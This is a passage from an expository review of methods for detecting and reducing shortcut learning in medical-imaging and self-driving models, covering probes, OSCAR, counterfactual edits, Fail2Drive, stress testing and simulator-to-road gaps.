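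The results don't rule out using maps to find candidates. Enrichment measures only whether the heat is in the chest, so it could not distinguish heat on a drain from heat on a collapsed lung. The team also did not ask radiologists to use the maps. A developer who looked through hundreds of them might still notice the same marker highlighted repeatedly. But a plausible map is poor evidence that an individual finding is correct.

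### Probes and OSCAR

Probes, the small classifiers that Pedersen and colleagues attached to a network, can also detect features other than a disease. If a probe can detect the patient's sex in a diagnostic model, that does not necessarily mean the model uses sex to make its diagnosis. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*.

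In one study, researchers trained a model to detect pleural effusion on 10,000 X-rays chosen so that all but 25 of the women's images showed an effusion and all but 25 of the men's did not. They trained a second model on equal numbers of all four combinations of sex and effusion status. On a balanced test set, the biased model was right only about a quarter of the time in its worst group, and the balanced model did much better. Yet a probe could identify sex almost equally well from both, with an AUC of 0.924 for the biased model and 0.909 for the balanced one. A network can carry information that has little effect on its decisions, so being able to read a feature from a model does not show that the model uses it.

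Achara and colleagues' own method, OSCAR, tries to measure use. For the effusion model it works as follows:

1. Train two more models on balanced data, one to detect effusion and one to predict sex.
2. Make a saliency map for every test image with each of the three models, divide the maps into regions and rank the regions by importance.
3. Take each region's median rank across all the images, which gives one profile per model.
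4. From the profiles of the tested model and the sex model, subtract the part that the balanced model's profile predicts.
5. Calculate the correlation between the two remainders.

A high correlation means that the tested model relies on the same regions as the sex model more than detecting effusion would explain. For the biased X-ray model, the correlation was between 0.90 and 0.92, depending on how the team divided the images. As the team raised the share of counterexamples in training to 40%, the correlation fell towards zero and accuracy in the worst group rose. OSCAR therefore tracked the model's reliance on sex much better than the probe did. Because OSCAR averages over a whole test set, it is also less vulnerable to the problem that Chapagai and colleagues found with saliency maps for individual cases.

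The method works only if the images are roughly aligned and the maps reflect what the model computes. The balanced model may still use sex a little, which would hide part of the effect. A correlation between regions is also less direct evidence than a paired test, which changes only the feature in question and leaves the rest of the case alone. The main limitation is that someone must already have identified the attribute and labelled it in every image.

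### Proxies that nobody listed

The Chinese mammograms show that a careful list of checks can miss a proxy. After finding the difference between the two sub-collections, Toufah and colleagues kept only the first and repeated their planned checks, which the data passed. Image dimensions necessarily gave an AUC of exactly 0.5, because every image had the same dimensions, and texture gave 0.581. The team then tested the serial number in each patient's identifier, which predicted cancer with an AUC of 0.993 because the file listed patients in long runs with the same diagnosis. A model given only the image has no access to this number, but it could still use the pattern if the scanner or its settings changed as the numbers went up, which the team did not test.

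Software can propose candidate proxies. *Slice discovery* methods sort a model's errors into groups of similar cases for a person to inspect. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) reports coherent groups of errors in chest X-rays and in street scenes with pedestrians, and *VISLIX* (2025) uses language models to describe such groups in words. GPT-4 also identified that the cheese and its location coincided in Nait El Barj and Sautory's mazes, which is further evidence that software can suggest a proxy.

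These tools can shorten the search. In the invented hospital archive, the drain detector missed 50 collapsed lungs, all without drains, and a slice discovery program might well group them. Someone still has to work out what the grouped cases share and test whether that explains the errors. Pedestrians whom a car fails to detect at night, for example, may simply be hard to see.

*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* criticises many of these programs for grouping images by the model's own internal features. Training encourages networks to ignore irrelevant differences between images, so errors caused by those differences may not be grouped together. This objection is weaker for proxies than for image noise, because a model that relies on a proxy has to represent it somehow.

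A bigger problem is that automated discovery depends on the model making mistakes. If every patient with a collapsed lung in the archive had a drain and nobody else did, the drain detector would make no mistakes for the software to group. Automated discovery can find a proxy that nobody thought of, but only if the data include cases where following it gives the wrong answer.

### Reducing reliance on a known proxy

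Once developers have identified a proxy, they can try to train a model that does not depend on it. The simplest method is rebalancing, which shows the model the rare combinations more often. Feature disentanglement changes the model as well. It divides the network's internal signal into one part for the disease, z₁, and one for the proxy, z₂, and penalises any statistical dependence D between them:

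> training loss = prediction errors for disease and proxy + λ × D(z₁, z₂)

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) compared several forms of disentanglement on X-rays in which sex matched the presence or absence of an effusion in 95% of training cases. The test set reversed this link. An ordinary model had an AUC of 0.46. Rebalancing alone, which makes better use of the counterexamples, raised it to 0.84, and adding the best form of disentanglement raised it only to 0.85. Disentanglement helped more in eye scans with an artificial proxy, where it raised the AUC from 0.90 with rebalancing to 0.98.

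Distillation transfers what one model has learned to another. In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) trained a "specialist teacher" on a small set of images without the proxy. A student model then learned from a larger, biased set while matching the teacher's predictions at several depths of the network. In one test, the proxy was a small square added to every X-ray in the biased set that showed a collapsed lung. A model trained without the teacher found all the collapsed lungs with a square and none of those without, a gap in sensitivity of 1.000. With the teacher, the gap fell to 0.079. When the proxy was faint noise across the whole image, the gap fell only to 0.377.

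The teacher needed a fifth of the original training data. Boland and colleagues had added the proxies themselves, so they knew that those images were clean. In a real archive, somebody would have to find images without the proxy, which is difficult if nobody knows what the proxy is.

Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, worked with real chest drains. Their explanation of the problem is that a model learns how common the disease is in each group and builds this into its scores. If 75% of training patients with drains have a collapsed lung, a drain alone justifies a score of 0.75. Their remedy adjusts the scores in each group as if the disease were equally common in both. For a score r from a group in which the disease has prevalence π, the adjustment to a common prevalence of 50% is

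> adjusted score = (r/π) ÷ [r/π + (1 − r)/(1 − π)]

A patient with a drain and a score of 0.75 ends up at 0.5, as does a patient without a drain who scores 0.25 in a group where the prevalence is 25%, because in both cases the rest of the image added nothing to the score.

Kina and Petersen fitted a more flexible version of this correction to a trained network. On the distinguishing cases, where the patient had a drain or the disease but not both, the AUC rose from 0.23 to 0.73. The network did not change, so it must already have detected some signs of collapse that the drains had outweighed. This is modest evidence that the model met Shah and colleagues' capability condition. On cases with both or neither, however, the AUC fell from 0.995 to 0.73 because the drain no longer helped. The test set had only 100 images, and a hospital would have to know whether each patient had a drain to apply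 the correction.

A model that has gone through any of these procedures needs testing again. Its scores have changed, so the old alarm threshold may no longer suit it, and it may perform worse on ordinary patients. Müller and Berens warn that it may also have moved to another proxy, citing DeGrave and colleagues' COVID-19 models, which could draw on many redundant clues. Testing only for the removed proxy would not detect this change. Developers should also repeat the checks that the original model passed, because a model that can no longer rely on drains is more likely to rely on the type of scanner. Boland and colleagues also tested their student model on X-rays from a different institution, where its AUC was 0.759, compared with 0.548 for the ordinary model.

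## Tests that change one thing at a time

Once a team suspects a proxy, it can run a paired test, which compares the model's behaviour on two versions of the same case that differ only in the suspected feature. The researchers who photographed 130 moles with and without ink did this. Because everything else stays the same, the team can attribute a consistent difference in behaviour to that feature.

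A full test changes both the suspected cue and the true cause, one at a time. To check whether a driving model brakes for warning signs, an engineer starts with a simulated scene where the car brakes and both a sign and an obstacle are present. The engineer removes the sign and runs the scene again, then puts the sign back, removes the obstacle and runs it a third time.

| Does the car still brake without the sign? | Does it still brake without the obstacle? | Most likely explanation |
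|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | It brakes for the obstacle, as intended |
| No | Yes | It brakes for the sign |
| No | No | It needs both, perhaps because the sign helps it to recognise the obstacle |
| Yes | Yes | Either one is enough, or it is braking for something else |

If the car brakes in all three runs, the engineer can remove the sign and the obstacle together. If the car then drives on, either one alone was enough to make it brake, so it would brake correctly for the fallen tree but also stop needlessly at the forgotten sign. If it still brakes, something else must be the cause, such as a junction ahead. If it did not brake in the original scene, it may have a capability failure, which this test cannot diagnose.

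Removing the sign is only half of the test, because a model that ignores everything would pass it. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) compares ways of hiding irrelevant road users from a planner to make it steadier, and reports that some of these methods worked only by also hiding road users that mattered.

Each version also needs several runs. Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, ran one unchanged scenario in the CARLA simulator five times with the same random seed and got two outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2 out of 100. If they had edited the scenario between two runs, they could have mistaken this variation for an effect of the edit.

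### Fail2Drive

In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) built 100 pairs of short test routes in CARLA. One route in each pair uses a standard CARLA situation, and the other keeps the same road and traffic but adds a change from one of 17 new scenario classes. The researchers ran seven learned driving models on every route with three random seeds.

They measured two things. The success rate is the share of routes a model finishes without a collision or violation, and the driving score multiplies the distance completed by a penalty for infractions. For either measure, the generalisation gap is the relative change within pairs:

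> generalisation gap = (score on changed routes − score on standard routes) ÷ score on standard routes

SimLingo, a vision-language model, succeeded on 79.3% of the standard routes and 55.0% of the changed ones, a relative drop of 30.6%. The success rates of the seven models fell by 22.8% on average.

A model can have a small gap and still perform poorly. Orion had the smallest drop in success (11.5%) but completed only 46.0% of the changed routes, fewer than SimLingo. The measure is also unstable when scores are low. In one category, UniAD's score rose by 84%, but only from about 7 points to 13.

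The size of the drop depended heavily on what had changed. The table gives average scores for the four models that did well on standard routes. Each score is the harmonic mean of driving score and success rate, which is low if either is low.

| Type of change | Example | Correct response | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant object | Construction site in the opposite lane | Drive on | −4.4% |
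| New reason to brake | An animal crosses instead of a pedestrian | Slow down or stop | −7.2% |
| New obstacle to steer round | Construction site without its usual cones | Go round it | −33.6% |
| New behaviour | Trucks block the whole road | Stop and wait | −53.6% |

The moderate drop in the braking tests suggests that the models had learned something fairly general about when to slow down. But two of the models were more likely to react correctly to a deer or a zebra, whose legs look a little like a person's, than to a pig or a crocodile.

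A rule-based program with access to the simulator's true state succeeded on 97.0% of the standard routes and 95.3% of the changed ones, so the changed routes can be solved, though not necessarily by a car using only cameras. The program is a fair comparison for PlanT 2.0, a learned planner that also receives the true positions of objects. PlanT's success rate fell from 85.0% on the standard routes to 58.0% on the changed ones.

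Newer models still do worse on changed routes than on standard ones. *AutoAgent0* (2026) lists two, BevAD and AlignDrive, whose success rates fell by between 17% and 18%. In *ROSE-Drive*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report 99.0% success on standard routes and 94.0% on changed ones for a system that adds separate skills, such as planning a path round an obstacle, to a driving model. But they had revised those skills using records from Fail2Drive itself, so the result is weak evidence of how the system would handle unfamiliar situations.

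These tests all run in CARLA, a simulator whose graphics are only partly realistic. Gerstenecker and colleagues argue that robustness in CARLA is necessary but not sufficient for robustness on real roads. Even "necessary" may be too strong for a model trained on real images, which could fail in CARLA only because the simulated images look different from its training data.

### Wrong objective or missing ability?

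PlanT 2.0 provides the best evidence of a proxy. It scored 100 at CARLA's usual construction site. When the researchers removed the cones and left only the large warning sign as the obstacle, it scored 0. Neither poor vision nor poor steering can explain this, because the simulator supplied the position of every object, and the score with the cones shows that PlanT could steer round a construction site. It also made the opposite mistake, swerving to avoid a mailbox that was not in its way but stood on the centreline, roughly where a cone might.

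The goal "steer round things arranged like cones" therefore predicts both the missed obstacle and the needless swerve, which is the kind of prediction Koch and colleagues require before attributing a goal to a system. Nobody has briefly retrained PlanT on sites without cones to test the capability condition. The result also comes from only a few routes, since 100 pairs across 17 classes is about six pairs per class.

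The evidence on TransFuser++, which uses a camera and a laser scanner, is more mixed. Its score fell from 33.15 to 0 when the researchers removed the warning sign from the construction site. But it was already failing at most of the ordinary construction sites, and it drew no box around some other unfamiliar obstacles that were clearly visible in its laser data. Gerstenecker and colleagues suspect that it had memorised the laser pattern of CARLA's standard site. If so, it may not have recognised an obstacle once the sign was gone, which would be a capability failure.

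On a blocked road, TransFuser++ detected a vehicle in its path but still planned to drive at full speed, so better vision would not have helped. It may have learned the wrong objective, such as following the lane unless a familiar pattern appears. Or it may have lacked the skill of waiting for a road to clear, because the models were trained only with obstacles they could get past.

The blocked-road pairs also differ from the others because their standard route has no obstacle, so the change adds a true cause and requires a new manoeuvre. Part of the 53.6% drop must come from the difficulty of that manoeuvre. In the hardest of these tests, a large wall blocked the road, and every model's score fell from around 100 to 0. Most of the walls carried a photograph of a road, which SimLingo mistook for a real road, but a score of 0 means that no model coped with the plain brick wall either.

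A lower score can also have a fairly harmless cause. When the researchers partly covered stop signs with snow or stickers, SimLingo's stopping violations rose from 6% to 33% of cases. It still recognised the signs but stopped too far back from the line.

Bulat and colleagues propose a way to measure a car's decision to attempt a manoeuvre separately from its ability to complete it. They change one quantity in steps, such as the width of the gap between two parked cars, and record two probabilities at each step. *Commitment* is the probability that the car tries to pass, and *competence* is the probability that it passes without touching anything. If the car stops trying at about the width where it stops succeeding, its decisions match its ability well.

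The researchers narrowed the gap left by the parked cars from 3.64 metres to nothing. TFv6, a successor to TransFuser++, stopped in all 12 runs where the gap was too narrow. SimLingo and another model, BridgeDrive, tried to pass at every width, even when the parked cars closed the road completely, and BridgeDrive pushed one of those cars as far as 55 metres. These two models' decision to go clearly did not depend on whether there was room. It is harder to tell whether they misjudged the gap or had never learned to take it into account.

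The usual driving score hid this difference. On the blocked widths, SimLingo averaged 52.2 points, while the systems that always stopped averaged between 37.8 and 40.6, because a car that forces its way through completes more of the route. A developer who chose models by this score could select for the wrong behaviour.

The same measurements can show how further training has changed a model. Bulat and colleagues tested a simulated warehouse robot at gaps between stacks of cartons. It stopped in all 15 runs where the gap was blocked, but got through in only 11 of the 35 runs where there was room. After they trained it further on demonstrations from other aisles, it got through in all 35 runs where there was room, but drove into the stacks in all 15 blocked runs. Testing only passable gaps would have given a perfect result and missed these collisions.

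### Editing real road images

In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested six publicly released driving models by making both kinds of change to real photographs. They erased a pedestrian near the car's path, which should alter the planned route or speed. Separately, they darkened the whole image to look like night, which they assumed should not affect the plan.

The researchers compared each model's plan with and without the pedestrian on 246 scenes from Singapore. The recorded car was usually standing still, so they also ran every scene with the model's speed input set to 4 and 8 metres per second. In 787 cases, the plan made without the pedestrian came within a metre of where that person was about to be. Putting the pedestrian back increased the plan's distance from them by at least half a metre, the threshold for real avoidance, in only 15 of those cases (1.9%).

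For every model, erasing the pedestrian from another set of scenes shifted the plans less than half as far as darkening the image did. Three models planned to drive faster when the image was darkened, one of them by 37%. The comparison is a little unfair, since darkening changes every pixel and erasing a pedestrian changes only a small patch. Sensitivity to light also doesn't show that a model has a wrong goal, because unstable perception could equally explain it.

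The lack of avoidance is more worrying, but the evidence for it also has limits. The plans covered only 2.5 seconds and the test was open-loop, so any later braking would not have counted. Some models also receive several frames at once, and frames from a stationary car are inconsistent with a speed of 8 metres per second. Still, only one of 53 such cases showed real avoidance at the recorded speed, so the artificial speeds do not seem to explain the result.

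*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) describes a test in which researchers erase the object that the model gave as its reason for acting, then run the model again to see whether its plan and its stated reason change together. If the plan stays the same, the stated reason probably did not produce it.

### Edited X-rays

Doctors can't X-ray a patient twice just to see what a model does without the chest drain, so researchers use image generators to produce the second picture. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such edits can expose a known shortcut. The team trained ten models to detect pleural effusion and, with each model, strengthened an artificial link between effusion and the direction of the X-ray beam. That direction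 often differs between patients lying in bed and patients who can stand.

They then edited each test image to look as if the beam had come from the other side. This changed the effusion prediction in 11% of cases for the model trained without the link and in 47% for the model trained with the strongest link. All ten models had AUCs between 0.72 and 0.84 on real images, so the ordinary test gave little sign of how much some of them relied on beam direction.

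The 11% is a useful baseline because it estimates how often the answer changes for reasons other than the shortcut. A hospital that has bought a single model has no unbiased version to compare it with. If 20% of the model's predictions changed, the hospital could not easily tell how many of those changes came from the editing.

Editing can alter more than the researchers intend. In a separate check, a classifier detected the new beam direction in 99.6% of edited images, but its effusion result matched the original patient's in only 72.6%. Some of those mismatches may be classifier errors, but the edit probably also added or removed signs of fluid. When the researchers edited the effusion itself, the classifier detected the intended change in only 65.9% of images. The paired test is therefore much less reliable here when it changes the true cause than when it changes the proxy.

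In *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025), a radiologist and a trainee judged 93% of 800 edited X-rays realistic, though the set contained no real X-rays for comparison. Adding one disease to a normal X-ray also raised the scores that existing models gave to other diseases. This suggests that the models treat any sign of illness as evidence for every other disease. However, the two readers also noticed an unrequested enlarged heart in 35–50% of the edits for most conditions, so a higher score for an enlarged heart may have been correct. Such unintended changes less easily explain why adding fluid in the lungs changed the score for a hernia.

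Traces of editing could affect a test's result even when a doctor can't see them. *PRISM* (2025) describes a classifier that kept reporting medical devices after the researchers had erased them from the images. The researchers attribute this to the link between devices and effusion in the training data, but the erased area might also have kept faint signs of the device. After they retrained the classifier with edited images, it gave the right answer. It may have learned what a device looks like, or that traces of editing mean "no device".

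Researchers can measure such effects by making an edit that should not matter. DeGrave and colleagues did this by swapping random patches of X-rays. Yang and colleagues pasted similar repairs onto empty road and found that the repairs accounted for 5–17% of the effect of erasing a pedestrian. The equivalent test for a chest drain would be to erase and redraw part of the image that contains no drain.

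### Altered patient descriptions

Written cases are easier to edit than images because changing a word leaves no visible trace. *DeVisE* (2025) changes one detail at a time in hospital admission notes. It contains 141,706 versions with an altered vital sign, such as blood pressure, and 25,025 with an altered age, gender or ethnicity. A model that predicts how ill patients are should respond to the vital signs and, in most cases, much less to ethnicity. The team used a language model to find the vital signs in the notes, and corrected errors in about 5% of them by hand.

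Changing one detail in a patient's record can make the record implausible. If the blood pressure changes from dangerously low to normal but the note still describes someone who is faint and receiving emergency fluids, a reader might reasonably ignore the new number. When the edit changes the patient's age, a different answer doesn't by itself show bias, because age often matters medically.

*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) adds a single phrase to an emergency case, for example that the patient has no insurance or needs an interpreter, without changing the symptoms. The comparison case has no added phrase, so a model might react to the extra text rather than its content. Comparing "uninsured" with "insured" would be a better test of whether the content matters.

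Comparing a model with clinicians can help show which changes in its answers are reasonable. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) gives 800 clinical cases, some with the patient's gender or style of writing altered, to both language models and clinicians. If clinicians also change their treatment decisions when a patient sounds unsure, the same change in a model is weaker evidence of a shortcut.

To test whether a model responds to the true cause, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) asks a language model to make the smallest realistic change to a case that would make a different answer correct. In one valid example, the weight of a patient who needs the blood thinner heparin changes from 50 kg to 100 kg, which changes the dose. But the same model writes the change and then answers the new question, so it could get both wrong in the same way. A doctor would have to check that the new answer is medically correct.

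### Searching for the failing case

Developers who do not yet suspect a particular proxy can let a program search a simulator for situations in which the car fails. Adaptive stress testing, which Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied to an aircraft collision-avoidance system, looks for the most likely way to reach a failure. At each moment t of a simulated run, the program chooses a disturbance xₜ, such as a pedestrian speeding up or an error in a sensor reading. It tries to find the sequence that gives the largest value of

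> log p(x₁) + log p(x₂) + … + log p(x_T), provided that the run ends in a failure

where p(xₜ) is the probability of that disturbance at that moment. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. Suppose a car hits a pedestrian either after one event with a probability of 1 in 1,000, or after three events with a probability of 1 in 20 each. Three such events together have a probability of 1 in 8,000, so the program should prefer the single event. (This treats the events as independent.)

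The program uses reinforcement learning, with a reward for making the car fail in ways that are likely to happen. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that a deep neural network found failures that were more likely to happen than those an older search method found, and needed less computing.

The result can only be as realistic as the simulator's probabilities. If the simulator makes pedestrians too likely to run into traffic, the search will keep finding cases where they do. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) point out that the method also tends to find crashes no car could have avoided, and to find the same kind of crash repeatedly. When they built knowledge about driving into the search, it found a wider variety of failures. Minimax-regret training is less prone to finding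 unavoidable crashes because it looks for cases where a better policy would have done better.

Adversarial scenario generation usually starts from recorded traffic and changes it until something goes wrong. *CounterScene* (2026) identifies the vehicle that matters most in a scene and alters its movement as little as possible. In one example it stops a following vehicle from braking, causing a rear-end crash. The crash is physically plausible, but if the car under test is in front, it reveals little about how that car drives. A small change in movement can also require very unusual behaviour from the other driver.

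Developers can rerun failures in a second simulator and discard those caused only by a quirk in the first. *Testing and Evaluation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, 2026) reports that failures found by a search are more likely to be valid when simulators agree on them.

Lee also describes a version that searches for cases where only one of two systems fails. Developers could use it before each software release to catch a change like the one after which Waymo's cars began to drive past school buses. The search would find such a case only if the simulator included school buses with working stop arms and counted passing one as a failure.

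A search also finds a failure without showing its cause. If a car hits a fallen tree, the engineers can rerun the scenario with a warning sign in front of the tree to check whether the car brakes only for signs.

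## Checking a driving simulator against real roads

Deleting a warning sign from a simulated road can show whether a car brakes for the sign or the obstacle, but only if the simulator allows an obstacle without a sign. If the same program generates the training and test scenes, and always puts a sign before an obstacle, a car that brakes for signs will behave the same in every test as one that brakes for obstacles. Running more of these tests won't help, because the 3/n rule bounds the failure rate only for the kinds of scenes tested.

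Better realism does not solve this problem either. A simulator could reproduce camera images perfectly and still put a sign before every obstacle. Even a perfect copy of real roads would contain unsigned obstacles only as often as real roads do. A cruder simulator that lets an engineer delete the sign is more useful for finding this proxy. Engineers still need realism to know whether a car that brakes in the simulated scene would also brake on the road.

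### Four parts of the reality gap

| Part | Example of a difference | How it could hide a wrong objective |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Simulated cameras have no glare or dirt | Simulated pedestrians all come from a few 3D models, and the car brakes only for those |
| Vehicle dynamics | Simulated tyres grip too well | Following too closely never leads to a crash |
| Behaviour of other road users | Simulated drivers always give way | Forcing a way into a junction scores as well as waiting for a gap |
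| Choice of scenarios | Every obstacle has a warning sign | Braking for signs scores as well as braking for obstacles |

Differences between simulated and real sensing or vehicle dynamics mostly cause capability failures. A car trained without glare may overlook a cyclist, and one trained with more grip than real roads provide may stop too late. The behaviour of other road users and the choice of scenarios are more likely to hide a wrong objective, because they determine whether a bad policy ever scores poorly.

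### What researchers have compared

Research on the gap between simulators and real roads concentrates on what sensors record and how traffic moves. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 235 peer-reviewed studies published since 2018. Of these, 179 tried to reduce the gap and 56 only measured it. The most common target was camera perception (56 studies), followed by traffic realism (50). Only 26 studies examined whether the test scenarios were valid.

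The survey found 132 studies that compared simulation directly with matching real data, though such data can be just a recording. Fifty-five studies used real surroundings, sensing and vehicle control together in the comparison. Another 49 used real surroundings and sensing but left out vehicle control, so they could not show how a car's actions change what it meets next. Fourteen compared a simulation only with another simulation.

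The measures were similarly narrow. Of the studies, 107 measured sensor data or perception, 96 the car's path or speed, 37 vehicle dynamics, and 34 safety outcomes such as collisions. Only 61 used more than one of these four groups of measures, and only three used all four. Even a study that uses several may not show that a difference in the images changes how the car drives, and therefore whether it passes the test.

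Lambertenghi and colleagues call for collections of paired runs, in which the same system meets the same scenario in simulation and in reality. Researchers could then count false confidence, where the system passes in simulation but fails in reality, separately from false alarms, where it fails only in simulation. A hidden proxy produces false confidence. Outsiders would find it hard to recheck most of the existing work, because 188 of the 235 studies surveyed released no code, data or other material. The survey leaves out industrial reports, so companies may have done better comparisons in private.

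### One small car, four kinds of test

A smaller experiment did make such paired comparisons. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, drove a model car around indoor tracks and repeated the runs in three artificial settings:

- In a software-in-the-loop test, the car, its sensors and its surroundings are all simulated.
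- In a vehicle-in-the-loop test, a real car moves around the room, but its driving software receives simulated sensor data.
- In a mixed-reality test, the car and its sensors are real, and a program inserts simulated objects into the sensor data.

They tested two driving systems. One was a neural network that had learned from 50 laps of recorded driving to steer directly from camera images. The other was a modular system that detected obstacles with a depth sensor and planned a path around them. The table shows how many runs ended in a crash or with the car off the road.

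| System and course | Physical test | Software-in-the-loop | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, easy course | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, obstacles at a bend | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, new room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Modular system, easy course | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
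| Modular system, obstacles at a bend | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Modular system, new room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 0 of 3 |

In total, the physical car failed in 7 of 29 runs and the fully simulated one in 5 of 29, but the two never failed in the same row of the table. A developer who saw only the totals might wrongly think the simulator was fairly accurate.

The simulated car's dynamics differed considerably from the real car's. On left turns, its turning radius was 0.81 metres smaller than the real car's 1.79 metres. Vehicle-in-the-loop testing removed this error because it used the real car. The simulated images also differed from real ones. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, simulated scenes with obstacles scored 0.21 and mixed-reality scenes scored 0.93. The mixed-reality score was high partly because most of each image came from the real camera.

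Perception seems to have contributed more to the failures than dynamics did. When the team gave the modular system the true positions of the obstacles at the bend, it completed all eight runs both in simulation and in reality. With its own sensor, it had failed half of the real runs, so the simulator's clean sensor data had hidden a capability failure.

The camera network's failures in the new room are harder to classify. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest that the simulator hid the change of surroundings because its visuals stayed the same. The network may have learned to steer partly by the background of its training room, which would be a proxy. But the new track also had narrower lane markings and a different floor colour, so the network may have failed to recognise the lane. Changing only the background would help distinguish these explanations. The evidence comes from only three runs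 of a toy-sized car. The researchers expect similar problems, though of a different size, with full-scale vehicles and industrial simulators.

### Pseudo-simulation

Building a realistic closed-loop simulator for every recorded street is expensive. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, propose a cheaper approximation, which they released as the second version of the NAVSIM benchmark. It works in two stages:

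1. The driving model receives a real recorded scene and plans four seconds of driving. A simple simulation carries out the plan among other vehicles that react to it, and gives it a score s₁.
2. The model then plans again from several nearby positions that the car might have reached by that time. The researchers prepare images of the view from each position in advance, using a 3D reconstruction of the recorded street. Each new plan i gets a score s₂ᵢ.

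The final score is

> s₁ × Σ wᵢs₂ᵢ

where the weights wᵢ add up to 1 and are largest for the positions closest to where the first plan ended. A model that drifts half a metre to the left is therefore judged mostly on how it recovers from there. An ordinary open-loop test would never put it in that position.

The team compared these scores with those from nuPlan, a closed-loop simulator, for 83 planners. The correlation was 0.89, so pseudo-simulation accounted for about 80% of the variation in closed-loop scores. The best single-stage method had a correlation of 0.83 and accounted for about 70%. Pseudo-simulation also needed about 13 plans per scene instead of 80.

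The benchmark is good at exposing models that copy their own past motion. In March 2026, a network that received only the car's motion history scored 14.1 out of 100 on the public leaderboard, while the best camera-based model scored 54.5. However, the scoring could hide a fault because it ignores any violation that the human driver also committed in the recording. This avoids penalising a car for crossing a line to get round an obstacle, but a model that runs a red light because the recorded driver did would also lose no points.

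The correlation also does not test the reconstructed images, because the planners in that comparison received the true positions of surrounding objects instead of camera images. The researchers tested the images separately with one camera-based model. Its planning score was 62.3 on real images and 61.0 on reconstructed images from the same camera positions. The score fell to 44.2 when the camera positions changed, although the model recognised roads and vehicles almost as well as before. This suggests that unfamiliar camera positions, rather than poor image quality, caused most of the drop.

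Cao and colleagues do not claim that their scores predict driving on real roads. Two simulators may agree only because they share mistakes. If traffic gives way too readily in both, a car that forces its way into junctions will score well in both.

*Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer* (Khor and Weng, 2025) reports a similar comparison outside driving. Simulation ranked 13 walking policies for a humanoid robot poorly, with a rank correlation below 0.25 with the real results. In a rougher test of five other policies, the simulated and real rankings agreed perfectly on one measure of performance but had a correlation of −0.3 on a measure of stability. A simulator that predicts one kind of result well may therefore predict another badly.

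### Replayed logs and world models

Developers can make simulations more realistic by starting from recorded drives. The simplest method replays the movements of other road users, who cannot react when the car does something new. Reconstructing the street in 3D gives the car's cameras a plausible view from a new position, and adding a traffic model lets other drivers respond.

A world model is a neural network that learns from recordings to generate what a car's sensors would receive next, given what the car does. Waymo, Wayve and Waabi have all built some kind of learned simulator. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that a learned simulator that matches recorded drives may still be wrong once the car leaves the recorded path. They recommend checking whether other road users react plausibly, whether views from new positions are correct and whether the simulated data from the different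 sensors is consistent.

A learned simulator could pick up the same coincidence as the driving model. If nearly every obstacle in a company's recordings had a sign in front of it, a simulator trained on them might add an obstacle whenever an engineer asked for a sign, or remove both when asked to remove one. This is an inference from how such simulators learn. Engineers can check for the problem by asking for a sign without an obstacle, or an obstacle without a sign, and inspecting the result. They should also compare the simulator with drives that neither it nor the driving model used in training.

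### How a high correlation can hide the failures that matter

Suppose a company tests four versions of its driving software in a simulator and on real roads (the numbers here are invented). The simulator matches the real road exactly in 99% of scenes. In the other 1%, the real road has an obstacle with no warning sign, but the simulator wrongly adds one. Later versions of the software drive better overall but rely more on signs.

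| Version | Success in simulation, all scenes | Success on roads, all scenes | Success on roads, unsigned obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 70.0% | 70% |
| B | 80% | 79.8% | 60% |
| C | 90% | 89.4% | 30% |
| D | 99% | 98.0% | 0% |

Across all scenes, the simulated and real results have a correlation above 0.999 and never differ by more than about one percentage point. But for unsigned obstacles alone, the correlation between the simulator's score and real success is −0.98. The company would release version D, which hits every unsigned obstacle.

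A simulator's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on distinguishing cases. To measure that, a developer needs to run those cases both in the simulator and in the real world, and count false confidence among them separately. The developer could do the real-world runs on a test track, using foam obstacles so that a collision does no harm.

### From the simulator to the street

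Some policies trained only in simulation can drive a full-sized vehicle. In *Sim2Real-AD*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) trained policies in the CARLA simulator and put them in an electric Ford van in Madison, Wisconsin, with no further training on real data. One program converted the van's camera images into the kind of overhead map the policies had used in CARLA, and another converted the policies' outputs into commands suited to the van. The better policy succeeded in 18 of 20 trials at following a car, 16 of 20 at avoiding a stationary obstacle and 15 of 20 at a stop sign.

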